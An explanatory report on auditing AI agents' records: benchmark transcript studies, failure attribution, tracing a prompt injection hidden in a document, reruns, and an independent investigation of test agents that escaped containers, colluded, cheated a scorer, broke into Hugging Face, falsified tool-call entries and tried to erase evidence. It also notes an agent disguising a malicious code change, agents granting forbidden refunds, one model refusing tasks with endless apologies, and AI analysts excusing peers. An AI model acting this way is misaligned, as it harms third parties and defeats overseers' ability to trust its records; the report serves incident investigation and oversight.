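Entries written after a takeover are worse than missing ones, because they look genuine. The attacker has the current key and the recorder's connection to the blockchain, so false entries receive valid tags and anchors. The tags and anchors don't show where the genuine entries end. Crosby and Wallach point out that nobody knows when a log's keeper turns dishonest. An investigator has to date the takeover from other evidence, and an error changes which entries the investigator trusts. If an intruder took over the machine at 13:50 and the investigator puts it at 14:30, Mara's approval at 14:02 will look reliable, although the intruder may have written it.

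## What can a reader infer from the trail?

Suppose the retailer obtains a complete, unaltered trail. It can establish what the agent did just by reading the trail accurately. To say which step went wrong, it also has to judge what the agent should have done. To say what caused that step, it has to know what would have happened under different conditions, which a record of actual events doesn't contain.

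### What the agent did

Most research on reading agents' records comes from people who test agents, not from people who investigate accidents. The usual result of a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, is the share that an agent passed. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which the transcripts gave a very different picture from the score. Some agents passed without doing the work. Web-browsing agents copied the benchmark's own answers from the internet instead of researching the question, and programming agents looked up the finished repair in the project's version history. Other agents failed for reasons that had little to do with ability. One research group raised an agent's performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages.

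A pass/fail score also doesn't show how much harm an agent did. An agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a company's code.

Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which the agent works in an airline's customer service and another model plays the customer. They used a strict score, pass^5, which is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all five of five attempts. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task has only about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of solving it all five times.

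The researchers first looked for tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks on which the stronger agents did relatively badly, because both patterns suggest that the task is at fault. Two language models then read the transcripts and applied a written rubric for deciding whether a failure was the agent's fault. The researchers checked every task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's written policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

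Without the flawed tasks, the average score of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original benchmark understated the agents' performance on sound tasks by about half. Given the two averages, the agents must have scored under 2% on the flawed tasks, which were therefore almost impossible to pass reliably. But the rubric applied only to failed runs, so it would have missed any grading error that let a wrong answer pass, and the corrected score may still be too high.

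The transcripts also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often, granting refunds, credits or upgrades that the policy forbade.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a worse distortion in its own results. It had given nine models 71 cybersecurity tasks, with ten attempts at each, and examined all 6,390 transcripts. About 30% of one model's transcripts were suspiciously long, at around 800 messages. In those, 95% of the model's messages were variations of an apology for not complying. It sent most of them through the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. In the scores, the attempts filled with apologies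 looked like failures to solve the task, although the model had never tried. Other models gave up partway through, and one wrote long letters of resignation.

Simple counts of messages and tool calls were enough to reveal the refusals. Detecting subtler behaviour required a language model to label messages one at a time, and the institute reports those labels without having validated them.

*A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) looks for patterns that predict success in 2,184 of the roughly 25,000 agent tests run by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could check a candidate solution, while taking five extra steps was associated with only a 3% higher chance of success. The main sources of failure were faulty tool calls, answers in the wrong format and restrictions in the test environment. Tasks with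 checkable answers may be easier, so these results don't show that making an agent check its work would double its success rate. Kirgis and colleagues advise against drawing causal claims from such patterns without an experiment.

All these studies used language models to do much of the reading, since nobody can read thousands of long transcripts. In the airline study, the researchers judged 25 tasks to be flawed. Measured against that list, GPT-5 found 23 of the flawed tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 but flagged nine sound ones. A team at Amazon that had checked the same benchmark by hand disagreed with Kirgis and colleagues on nine of the 50 tasks. Models are useful for a first pass, as long as a person examines what they flag.

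Models do much worse when the transcript lacks the decisive fact. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied silent failures, in which an agent leaves the task undone but reports no error and ends with a fluent reply. They asked the language model Mistral-24B to judge 660 runs, 64 of which had succeeded. It called 99% of the runs failures, and its stated confidence was no better than chance at ranking failed runs above successful ones. Success depended on the final state of a database, and a successful run could end with the same polite hand-off to a human as an abandoned one.

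A reader also has to know which entries belong together. For the 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic could follow whole sessions of Claude Code and measure how long the agent worked before it stopped. The researchers could not group requests into sessions when other companies' agents used Anthropic's models through its public API. For those agents, they could classify a single tool call by its apparent risk, but they could not tell how long an agent had worked on its own or how its behaviour developed over a run.

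### Which step went wrong

Once the retailer knows what the agent did, it will want to find the mistake. Researchers call this failure attribution, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it a precise definition. Take a failed run, replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, and let the later actions follow correctly from it. If the changed run succeeds, the action at step *t* was a decisive error. A run can contain several, so the definition picks the earliest:

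*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which *Z*(run) = 1 and *Z*(run corrected at *t*) = 0

Here *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. In Mara's case, the definition would probably identify the call that named no database, since a call that named staging would have left the production table intact. The definition covers only the agents' actions, so it can't identify the settings file that filled in "production", though an engineer might reasonably blame that file instead.

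Zhang and colleagues collected 184 logs of failed runs, in which teams of agents tried to answer difficult questions, into a dataset called Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels, and discussed those until they agreed. The procedure did not include rerunning the runs with corrections, so the labels record the experts' judgement of which correction would have saved each run.

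The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step more often when it went through the log one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases. For logs of at most ten steps, reading everything at once did worse than picking a step at random. For logs of more than about 90 steps, every method's accuracy was close to zero.

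These numbers look better for a reader who only wants to know where to start. When GPT-4o read the whole log once, its answer was within five steps of the right one 43% of the time on the longer, hand-crafted logs. In those cases, a reader with a hundred steps to search would need to check only about a dozen.

Many runs contain more than one error, and *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find all of them. Human annotators marked 841 errors in 148 records, which follow the OpenTelemetry format. A model had to give both the location and the type of each error. The best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on research tasks and 5.0% on programming tasks. On location alone, it scored 54.6% and 23.8%. Length was part of the problem, because the average programming record had more than 600,000 tokens and some models couldn't take in the longest ones. The researchers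 had also added instructions to the programming tasks to provoke more errors, so the records may contain more errors than ordinary runs.

Models and methods have improved since. Naagarajan and Streif report that the best published scores for finding the step on Who&When are 28% for the hand-crafted logs and 52% for the others. A larger successor, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs, according to *ReCast* (2026). *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated", meaning scores can hardly rise further.

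That result may overstate how close the problem is to being solved for single agents, because of how the benchmark was built. Its creators took successful runs, inserted an error at one step and kept the runs that then failed. Inserting the error provides a known right answer without hours of expert labelling, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that it can also leave traces that reveal the answer.

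In the runs of one agent, which plays a text game, the written reasoning stopped after the inserted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning located the error in 310 of 311 runs. A basic classifier that used only the words of one step at a time found it in all 311, and in 95% of a second agent's runs. Yet many mistakes are visible only when a reader compares steps. In one run, the agent says a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that it hasn't found the book. The classifier processed each step separately, so it can't have detected the contradiction.

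Models trained on the benchmark's answers learned the same trick and scored almost 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1, which had no such training. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by no more than nine points.

Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted errors with failures that agents produced on their own. A method tested on it reads a run turn by turn and must raise its first alarm at the first wrong turn.

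| Method | Correct on inserted errors | Correct on natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier that sees one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

Investigators deal with natural failures, so the right-hand column is the relevant one. Both language models found the first wrong step in 30 of 55 cases. The sample is small, and the two groups of failures come from different kinds of task, but this result is better evidence about real investigations than a near-perfect score on inserted errors. A company that trained a log reader on inserted errors might end up with a tool that works only on the benchmark.

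Some failed runs contain no wrong step. Naagarajan and Streif found that on some groups of τ-bench runs, a rule that always picks the last step matches the label 67% to 96% of the time, without using anything in the log. In most of these runs, the agent did nothing harmful but gave up and handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible. By convention, the label marks the step where the agent gave up.

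To find out how many failures had a turning point, the researchers checked after every database change in each failed run whether the correct actions could still produce the right result. The agent made a change that made the right result impossible in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1%. The share ranged from 0% for one agent on airline tasks to 87.4% for another on telephone-support tasks.

Zhang and colleagues' definition would still count giving up as an error, because carrying on correctly would have made the run succeed. Both approaches are reasonable, but a reader needs to know which one is being used. When Naagarajan and Streif told a language model that the point of giving up counted as decisive, its accuracy on one group of runs rose from 41% to 85%. Most of its earlier answers that had been marked wrong reflected a different definition of the decisive step. An investigator who blames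 a failure on a single step should therefore explain what makes that step decisive.

### Tracing a harmful action backwards

A reader who knows which step went wrong still has to work out what led to it. Suppose an agent that handles a company's correspondence reads 40 documents and then emails a confidential price list to a stranger. The company suspects that one of the documents contained a hidden instruction.

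Security researchers have long traced intrusions backwards through logs of system events. Samuel King and Peter Chen described an early system for this, BackTracker, in 2003. An investigator gives it a suspicious file or process, and it works back through the log, adding whatever could have influenced something already on its list. For the email, this would go as follows:

1. The search starts with the connection that carried the email at 15:20, and the log shows that the agent's process opened it.
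2. It adds everything that reached this process before 15:20, which includes the 40 documents, the user's request and a settings file. It ignores a document that the agent opened at 15:25, because a later event can't have caused an earlier one.
3. It then looks for the origin of each item. Document 17, for example, came from a mail program that received it from outside the company at 11:00.

This rules out most of what happened on the machine. But all 40 documents remain possible causes of the email, because the log shows only that the process read them before sending it. Researchers call this problem dependency explosion, and it gets worse with every step. If the agent then writes ten files, there are 400 possible links between documents and files, and all 40 documents become possible influences on any program that reads one of those files. Bao and colleagues limit the spread of their kernel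 labels by starting a new label for each independent request, but this doesn't help when a single request leads the agent to read all 40 documents.

In 2013, Kyu Hyung Lee, Xiangyu Zhang and Dongyan Xu presented BEEP, which narrows the list of inputs that could have affected an ordinary program's output. It relies on the fact that most long-running programs spend their time in a loop. A web server handles one request on each pass through its loop, and a mail program handles one message. BEEP finds these loops in the program's machine code and makes the program log the start and end of each pass, which it treats as a separate unit. An output then depends on the inputs in its own unit, and on other units only if data passed between them through the program's memory. If a mail program opens 40 messages and saves an infected attachment from the 17th, BEEP can connect the attachment to that message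 alone.

An agent also runs in a loop and calls the model once on each pass, so a recorder could easily mark each call as a unit. Dividing the run this way removes almost nothing from the list, however, because each unit depends on nearly everything that came earlier. Every call includes the whole history, so the model's input contains all 40 documents by the time it writes the email, and the network computes each new token from all the tokens before it.

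If the stranger's address appears only in document 17, that document probably led the agent to use it. The address is less helpful in identifying the document if the agent looked it up in a directory, or if several documents mention the same person.

A developer can also design the agent so that the units are meaningful. For example, a separate sub-agent could read each document with an empty history and return only a date and an amount. The agent that writes emails would never see the full documents, so a hidden instruction could not easily reach it. Any remaining influence would have to pass through a short, recorded message. However, no part of the system could then compare two documents in detail, which may be what the company wants the agent to do.

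### Rerunning the agent with one document removed

Backward tracing produces a list of possible causes, which an investigator can test by experiment. For example, the investigator can rerun the agent without document 17 and see whether it still sends the price list.

One rerun proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the agent sent the email in 18 of 20 reruns with all the documents and in none of 20 without document 17, that would be strong evidence that the document led the agent to send it. The evidence would be stronger if the result held when the investigator replaced document 17 with a harmless document of similar length, because removing a document also shortens the input and moves everything after it.

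Testing all 40 documents this way would take 800 reruns. If a single document is responsible, the investigator can instead remove half of the remaining candidates in each round and continue with whichever half contains it. This takes at most six rounds, or 120 reruns.

The shortcut can fail when causes combine. If two documents contain the same instruction, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the investigator may wrongly clear both. If the instruction works only because another document makes the stranger look like a customer, removing either document stops the email. Removing the user's request also stops it, because the agent would not have sent anything if nobody had asked it to deal with the mail. People still have to decide which of the things the email depended on was at fault.

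The rerun also has to start before the agent first opened document 17, so that the agent rewrites everything it wrote after that point. After reading the document, the agent may have written a summary that repeats the instruction. If the investigator deletes the document from the final input but leaves the summary, the agent may send the email anyway, and the document will appear to have had no effect.

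During the rerun, the scaffold must not send real emails. It can return the recorded result for each tool call, but only while the agent makes the same calls as before. Without document 17, the agent may run a new search, for which the trail has no result. The investigator then needs a copy of the company's systems as they were at the time of the original run. Naagarajan and Streif could replay hundreds of runs because τ-bench can restore its database to a known state. Few companies could restore their mail server, their files and every website the agent visited.

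### Why the same input can produce different outputs

Part of the variation between reruns is deliberate. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same input always produces the same text.

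In practice, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the answer, because computers round their results. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits may have to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A model's server groups requests from many users into batches. The size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers for each request, so a user's result can depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the model then bases the rest of its text on that token. In an agent, one changed word in a tool call can change the rest of the run.

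Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025. They asked an open model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

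The researchers rewrote the parts of the software where batch size affected the order of the additions, and all 1,000 answers were then the same. The fix made the server slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some improvement. The slowdown matters a lot to a company that serves millions of users, but little to an investigator who needs a few hundred reruns. However, the investigator can't apply the fix to the original run. If the server didn't use such software on the day of the email, the run's exact result may depend on other users' requests, which no customer's trail will contain.

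### What an exact replay requires

To reproduce a run token for token, someone has to have recorded everything that influenced the result:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the weights | A provider may update a model without changing its name. |
| The full input, as tokens | It includes the provider's own instructions, the tool descriptions and any hidden reasoning from earlier calls. |
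| The sampling settings | Temperature and similar settings determine how the software picks a token. |
| The seed | This is the number from which the software generates its random choices. |
| The numerical setup | The type and number of chips, the precision of the numbers, the software version and the handling of batches all affect rounding. |
| The results of every tool call | The model's next input depends on them. |

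An operator whose agent uses a commercial model can record the tool results, its own part of the input and the settings it chose. The provider holds most of the rest, which sometimes includes the only readable copy of the model's full reasoning, as it did in the README job. An operator that wants exact replays therefore has to arrange them with the provider before anything goes wrong.

The experiment with document 17 compares how often the email appears in two sets of runs, so it doesn't need this much precision, but it does need the same version of the model. If the provider has withdrawn that version by the time of the investigation, the reruns show only how its successor behaves.

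### Checking that the claimed model wrote the recorded text

If replays were always exact, an auditor could also use them to check whether a reply came from the model named in the trail. Suppose the trail attributes a reply to a well-known model, but the retailer suspects that the provider secretly used a cheaper one, or that the operator wrote the reply itself. The auditor could run the named model again and compare the texts. Because of rounding, an honest provider might fail such a test, so a practical check has to tolerate small differences and still detect large ones.

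TOPLOC, a method that researchers at Prime Intellect published in 2025, uses the activations in the network's last layer. While the model writes, the provider stores a compact fingerprint of the largest of these numbers, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The auditor later runs the recorded text through the claimed model and compares the activations with the fingerprint. This is faster than generating the text again, because the auditor already has all the tokens and the chip can process them together. A different model or input changes the activations much more than the slight differences caused by rounding.

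DiFR, also from 2025, can work without stored activations. In one version, the auditor uses the same seed as the provider and works out which token the claimed model would have picked at each point. An honest provider's text should match almost everywhere, except where two tokens were nearly tied. Many clear mismatches suggest a different model or different settings. In tests, about 300 tokens were enough to detect a provider that had rounded the model's weights to four bits each, a common way to save money.

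An auditor needs the model's weights for either check. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but only the provider or someone it trusts with the weights can check a closed one. The checks also test only whether the recorded output came from the recorded input. An operator that wanted to hide document 17 could run the genuine model on an input without it, keep trying until the model wrote something harmless, and put that exchange in the trail, and both checks would pass. To catch the substitution, an investigator would need either a hash of the original exchange that was sent outside the operator's control on the day of the email, or the provider's own record of what it received.

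## How well did the logs serve the Hugging Face investigation?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can use a given flaw to break into a program. Each agent ran in a container, which should have cut it off from the internet and from other agents. But the containers shared a service for installing software packages, and about 1,200 agents used it to leave one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and they worked together on ways to cheat the test's automatic scorer. They also reached the internet through the package service, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

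The incident is a demanding test of an audit trail because the agents had a reason to tamper with their own records. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. (OpenAI's version of the test apparently made no such check.)

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they could establish from the records in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

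### What the records contained

The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, each with the agent's raw chain of thought, and a copy of 1.2 million entries from the main message board. Most of these entries were fragments, because agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. The researchers identified nearly 6,000 files and about 63,000 ordinary messages. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

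The board worked as a second trail, though nobody designed it as a log. Every message on it came from some agent's action, so a complete set of transcripts would contain that action. The researchers could match messages to transcripts and follow a discovery from the agent that made it to the agents that used it. On 10 July, for instance, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal private files. Another agent repeated the method and posted it, and hundreds joined in. That afternoon, a third agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

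Wijk and colleagues put the discovery of the credentials at 9:40, the first leak of files at 4:40 and the first commands at around 16:00. OpenAI's technical report gives 9:41, 4:38 and 16:07 for the same events. The close match suggests that the sequence is right, although the two accounts aren't fully independent. OpenAI drew on the outside investigation, and the outside researchers relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details.

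The reports differ more on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate. The records are therefore much better evidence for the order of events than for either account of the motive.

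### Checking the transcripts against the message board

On their first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding file fragments, and looked for the action that wrote each one. They could find the author of only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then ran a larger check and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

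For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search. It collected the ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July by the two models involved that mentioned the board's location and the prefix that agents used for their messages. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. They drew a new sample of 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action. For six more, they found the agent that probably wrote the message, or a script of that agent's, but not the action itself. (The rows of their table add up to 101, so one of the counts must be slightly off.)

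They conclude that the agents in the final set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of it because many have gaps. With a sample of 100, the 93% has a margin of error of about five points. The larger limitation is that the check compares the transcripts only with the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board would appear in neither source, so no sample of messages could reveal it.

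Still, this test is useful for any audit trail and easy to run, because it needs only a second source that the operator did not derive from the first. Here it showed that the collection of transcripts, which must have looked substantial on the first visits, left out most of the attack.

### Missing times and lost activity

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run, but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues found places where a transcript happened to show the time, for example because an agent asked the computer for the date or received a dated reply from a website, and estimated the times of the actions in between. Often this was possible only because the agent had internet access that OpenAI hadn't intended.

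They tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covers stretches where estimating is easy. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes. It said that recovering exact times for all the actions would take too much time and computation.

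Errors of a few minutes in the estimated times can change which agent appears to have acted first. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool call before the agent that announced a working method to the board did. Because not every log entry has a time, the researchers can't tell whether those three made the discovery independently or the estimates are wrong.

Some activity was missing from the transcripts. Containers sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased recent events from both the transcript and the agent's memory but left messages on the board intact. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from these lost periods. The same agent sent both, and in its later reasoning it mentioned finding messages from itself that it did not remember sending. The researchers estimate that resets erased 3 to 4% of these agents' activity after they found the board. Other transcripts seem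 to stop too early, since three sampled messages appeared on the board between half an hour and three and a half hours after their authors' transcripts ended.

Agents also communicated elsewhere, including on an earlier board on the same package service, through an outside file-sharing service and in datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board holds at least 95% of the messages that passed through the package service. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate plausible but did not examine it closely.

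The board's contents are also open to some doubt, because OpenAI copied them on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the package service. In the transcripts the researchers had, agents tried to delete or edit messages but never succeeded. Those transcripts only went up to 13 July, however, and agents could have altered messages later. If OpenAI had regularly sent hashes of the board to a separate system, the researchers could have checked whether messages had been altered.

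The investigators couldn't fill these gaps themselves, because they had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. They also couldn't rerun the agents with one message removed to see whether that message had led an agent to join the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had withdrawn from use, even for its own researchers.

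### AI systems as readers

Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, because most were very long, often many millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They ran twelve searches over the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. Other agents then wrote up the results in well over a thousand pages.

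The work used about $400,000 of API credits, or around $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free of charge. Reading is the main expense for a trail of this size, since the text of all 1,300 transcripts would take up only about 52 gigabytes, even at ten million tokens each.

The AI analysts made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, which the researchers discovered only on their third visit. They expect other errors remain, because the analysts' reports were hard to check against such long and cryptic material.

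The analysts were also too generous to the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

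GPT-5.6 Sol powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, so it had already cooperated with other agents in activity that it described as out of scope in its written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they say they might have missed such lies. They also could not rule out that reading so many transcripts of collusion made the analysts more likely to collude.

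Ordinary error and excessive charity seem enough to explain the mistakes the researchers describe. Still, the models they name in their methods all belong to the GPT-5.6 family, and a future investigation could sensibly have a model from another developer read at least a sample of the same transcripts. A different model might share some of the same weaknesses, but it would have less reason to favour these agents, and people could look more closely at the transcripts on which the two disagreed.

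### Entries that agents falsified

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain tool-call entries that agents had falsified, so they don't match what happened on the machine. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of whether falsification worked, and no run in which an agent falsified many entries to achieve something further. They could not rule out more careful falsification, which would be harder to spot. The count of 96 is probably too low, because the AI classifier that produced it missed some known examples.

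Far more agents showed interest in tampering than succeeded at it. At least 20% of the agents wrote about altering their transcripts, or about half by looser criteria. Whenever an agent explained its purpose, it wanted to fool the automatic scorer rather than a human. The researchers looked for agents that disguised their chain of thought to mislead the scorer and found none. This helped the investigation a great deal, because agents often described their plans to falsify the record in a part of it that they left unaltered.

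Some agents also wanted to remove past entries that showed them cheating. The researchers found no case of an agent succeeding before 13 July, when the period they examined ended. Agents did edit or delete log files inside their own containers, but these were local copies, and the edits did not affect the transcripts that OpenAI's system recorded separately. Several agents recognised this in their reasoning, and one called the local log "Not source of truth".

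OpenAI had put the stored record out of the agents' reach, but not the component that ran their tool calls. Once agents could interfere with that component, the recorder received false results and stored them as usual. Sealing the entries would only have preserved the false results. Both the record and the component have to be beyond an agent's control, even if the agent has taken over the machine it works on. A second record, kept on the network or at the service the agent contacts, could also expose a false entry.

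OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with what the outside researchers found, which was false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs, or may be counting only attempts to rewrite earlier entries, but its report does not explain the difference. The researchers' finding is more specific and includes worked examples, so it seems safer to assume that a monitor reading those transcripts would also have seen the false entries.

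### The alerts before the attack

The outside researchers were not allowed to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI's own report is the main source on both, and it shows that staff had noticed parts of the problem weeks before the attack.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. | The report describes no immediate response. |
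| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board. | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
| 5 July | The package service had failed under heavy use by agents. Responders found that someone had gained administrator rights over it. | OpenAI replaced the service and blocked the known flaws. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. |
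| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity linked to the package service. | OpenAI began stopping the tests within six hours. |

Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI's timeline lists no internal alert between then and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack. By 19 July, Hugging Face had shut the agents out and published a notice of the break-in.

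The two companies connected their investigations by matching their records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in it had suffered. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own logs. Neither company could have identified the attackers so quickly from its own records alone.

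OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp in early July how significant the message board was. The June alert is the clearest missed opportunity, because responders had correctly identified both the board and the test the agents came from. They had enough information to stop the test but judged that they didn't need to.

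OpenAI now monitors agents' chains of thought in far more of its research. It claims that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face and over nine days before the alert that led OpenAI to act. The claim is plausible, since agents began posting on the new board about two and a half days before the first leak of files, and they wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI built this monitoring after it knew what to look for, and its report doesn't give the system's false alarm rate. The outside researchers did not see the report before publication and did not check the claim.

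An earlier alert would have helped only if it had also led to a different decision from the one in June. OpenAI has changed its procedure accordingly, which may matter more than the monitoring itself. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### The terms of access

OpenAI, METR and Redwood jointly set the terms of the outside investigation. The researchers could address seven questions, almost entirely about one week in July. The investigation did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it arose in training or how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited that report to 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought, although the private version contained more than 100. It also withheld some details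 of how it trained the main model.

Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment beyond the free credits. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

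Some critics of the arrangement thought the team was far too small and the scope too narrow, and asked why nobody outside OpenAI was examining the agents' takeover of the company's own systems. Others said an investigation should not count as independent if the company can edit the report and decide whether to invite the same people again. They contrasted the arrangement with US transport accident investigations, in which a federal agency has its own powers of access and publishes its own findings. One proposal was to require such access by law for incidents above a certain severity.

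OpenAI did give the researchers more than it first agreed to. It had planned a single visit of about two days, then invited them back twice and supplied a much larger set of transcripts. But the investigation also supports the critics. After the first visit, the researchers sent OpenAI an optional request for broader data, and OpenAI chose to keep using the existing set to save time. It provided the larger set only after its own check confirmed that the first one covered about 30% of the activity. If it had declined again, the researchers could have reported that most of the transcripts were missing, but they would have had no power to obtain them.

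## Is a model's written reasoning a record of why it acted?

The July investigation relied heavily on text that most action logs lack. When Mara's agent deleted the wrong table, the log could show the call that the model proposed and the command that ran, but not why the model chose that call. The chain of thought seems to provide that reason. People can read it, and the model writes it before the action and uses it as input while producing the action.

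A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, computes each new token by passing numbers through a stack of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the network writes a token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. If a network can do at most 50 steps in a pass, and a task takes 500 steps that each need the result of the one before, the network has to put intermediate results into words at least nine times. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes written reasoning as the model's working memory.

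This argument supports the claim that the text influences the action, at least on hard tasks, but it doesn't show that the text states every influence. The agent that emailed a price list to a stranger might have written, "This customer wants current prices, so I'll send the list." That sentence may well have led to the email, but it doesn't mention document 17, which is why the agent took the stranger for a customer.

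To test whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer, researchers alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and the effect varied widely by task, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). Testing whether the reasoning leaves something out is harder, because the researcher has to know what influenced the model.

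### Planting a hint

Researchers get around this by planting the influence themselves. In Young's version, the experiment goes as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. Say it picks C.
2. It gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. If the model now picks B, the researcher counts the hint as the cause. All other cases drop out.
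4. The researcher checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If it does, the reasoning is "faithful" in that case.

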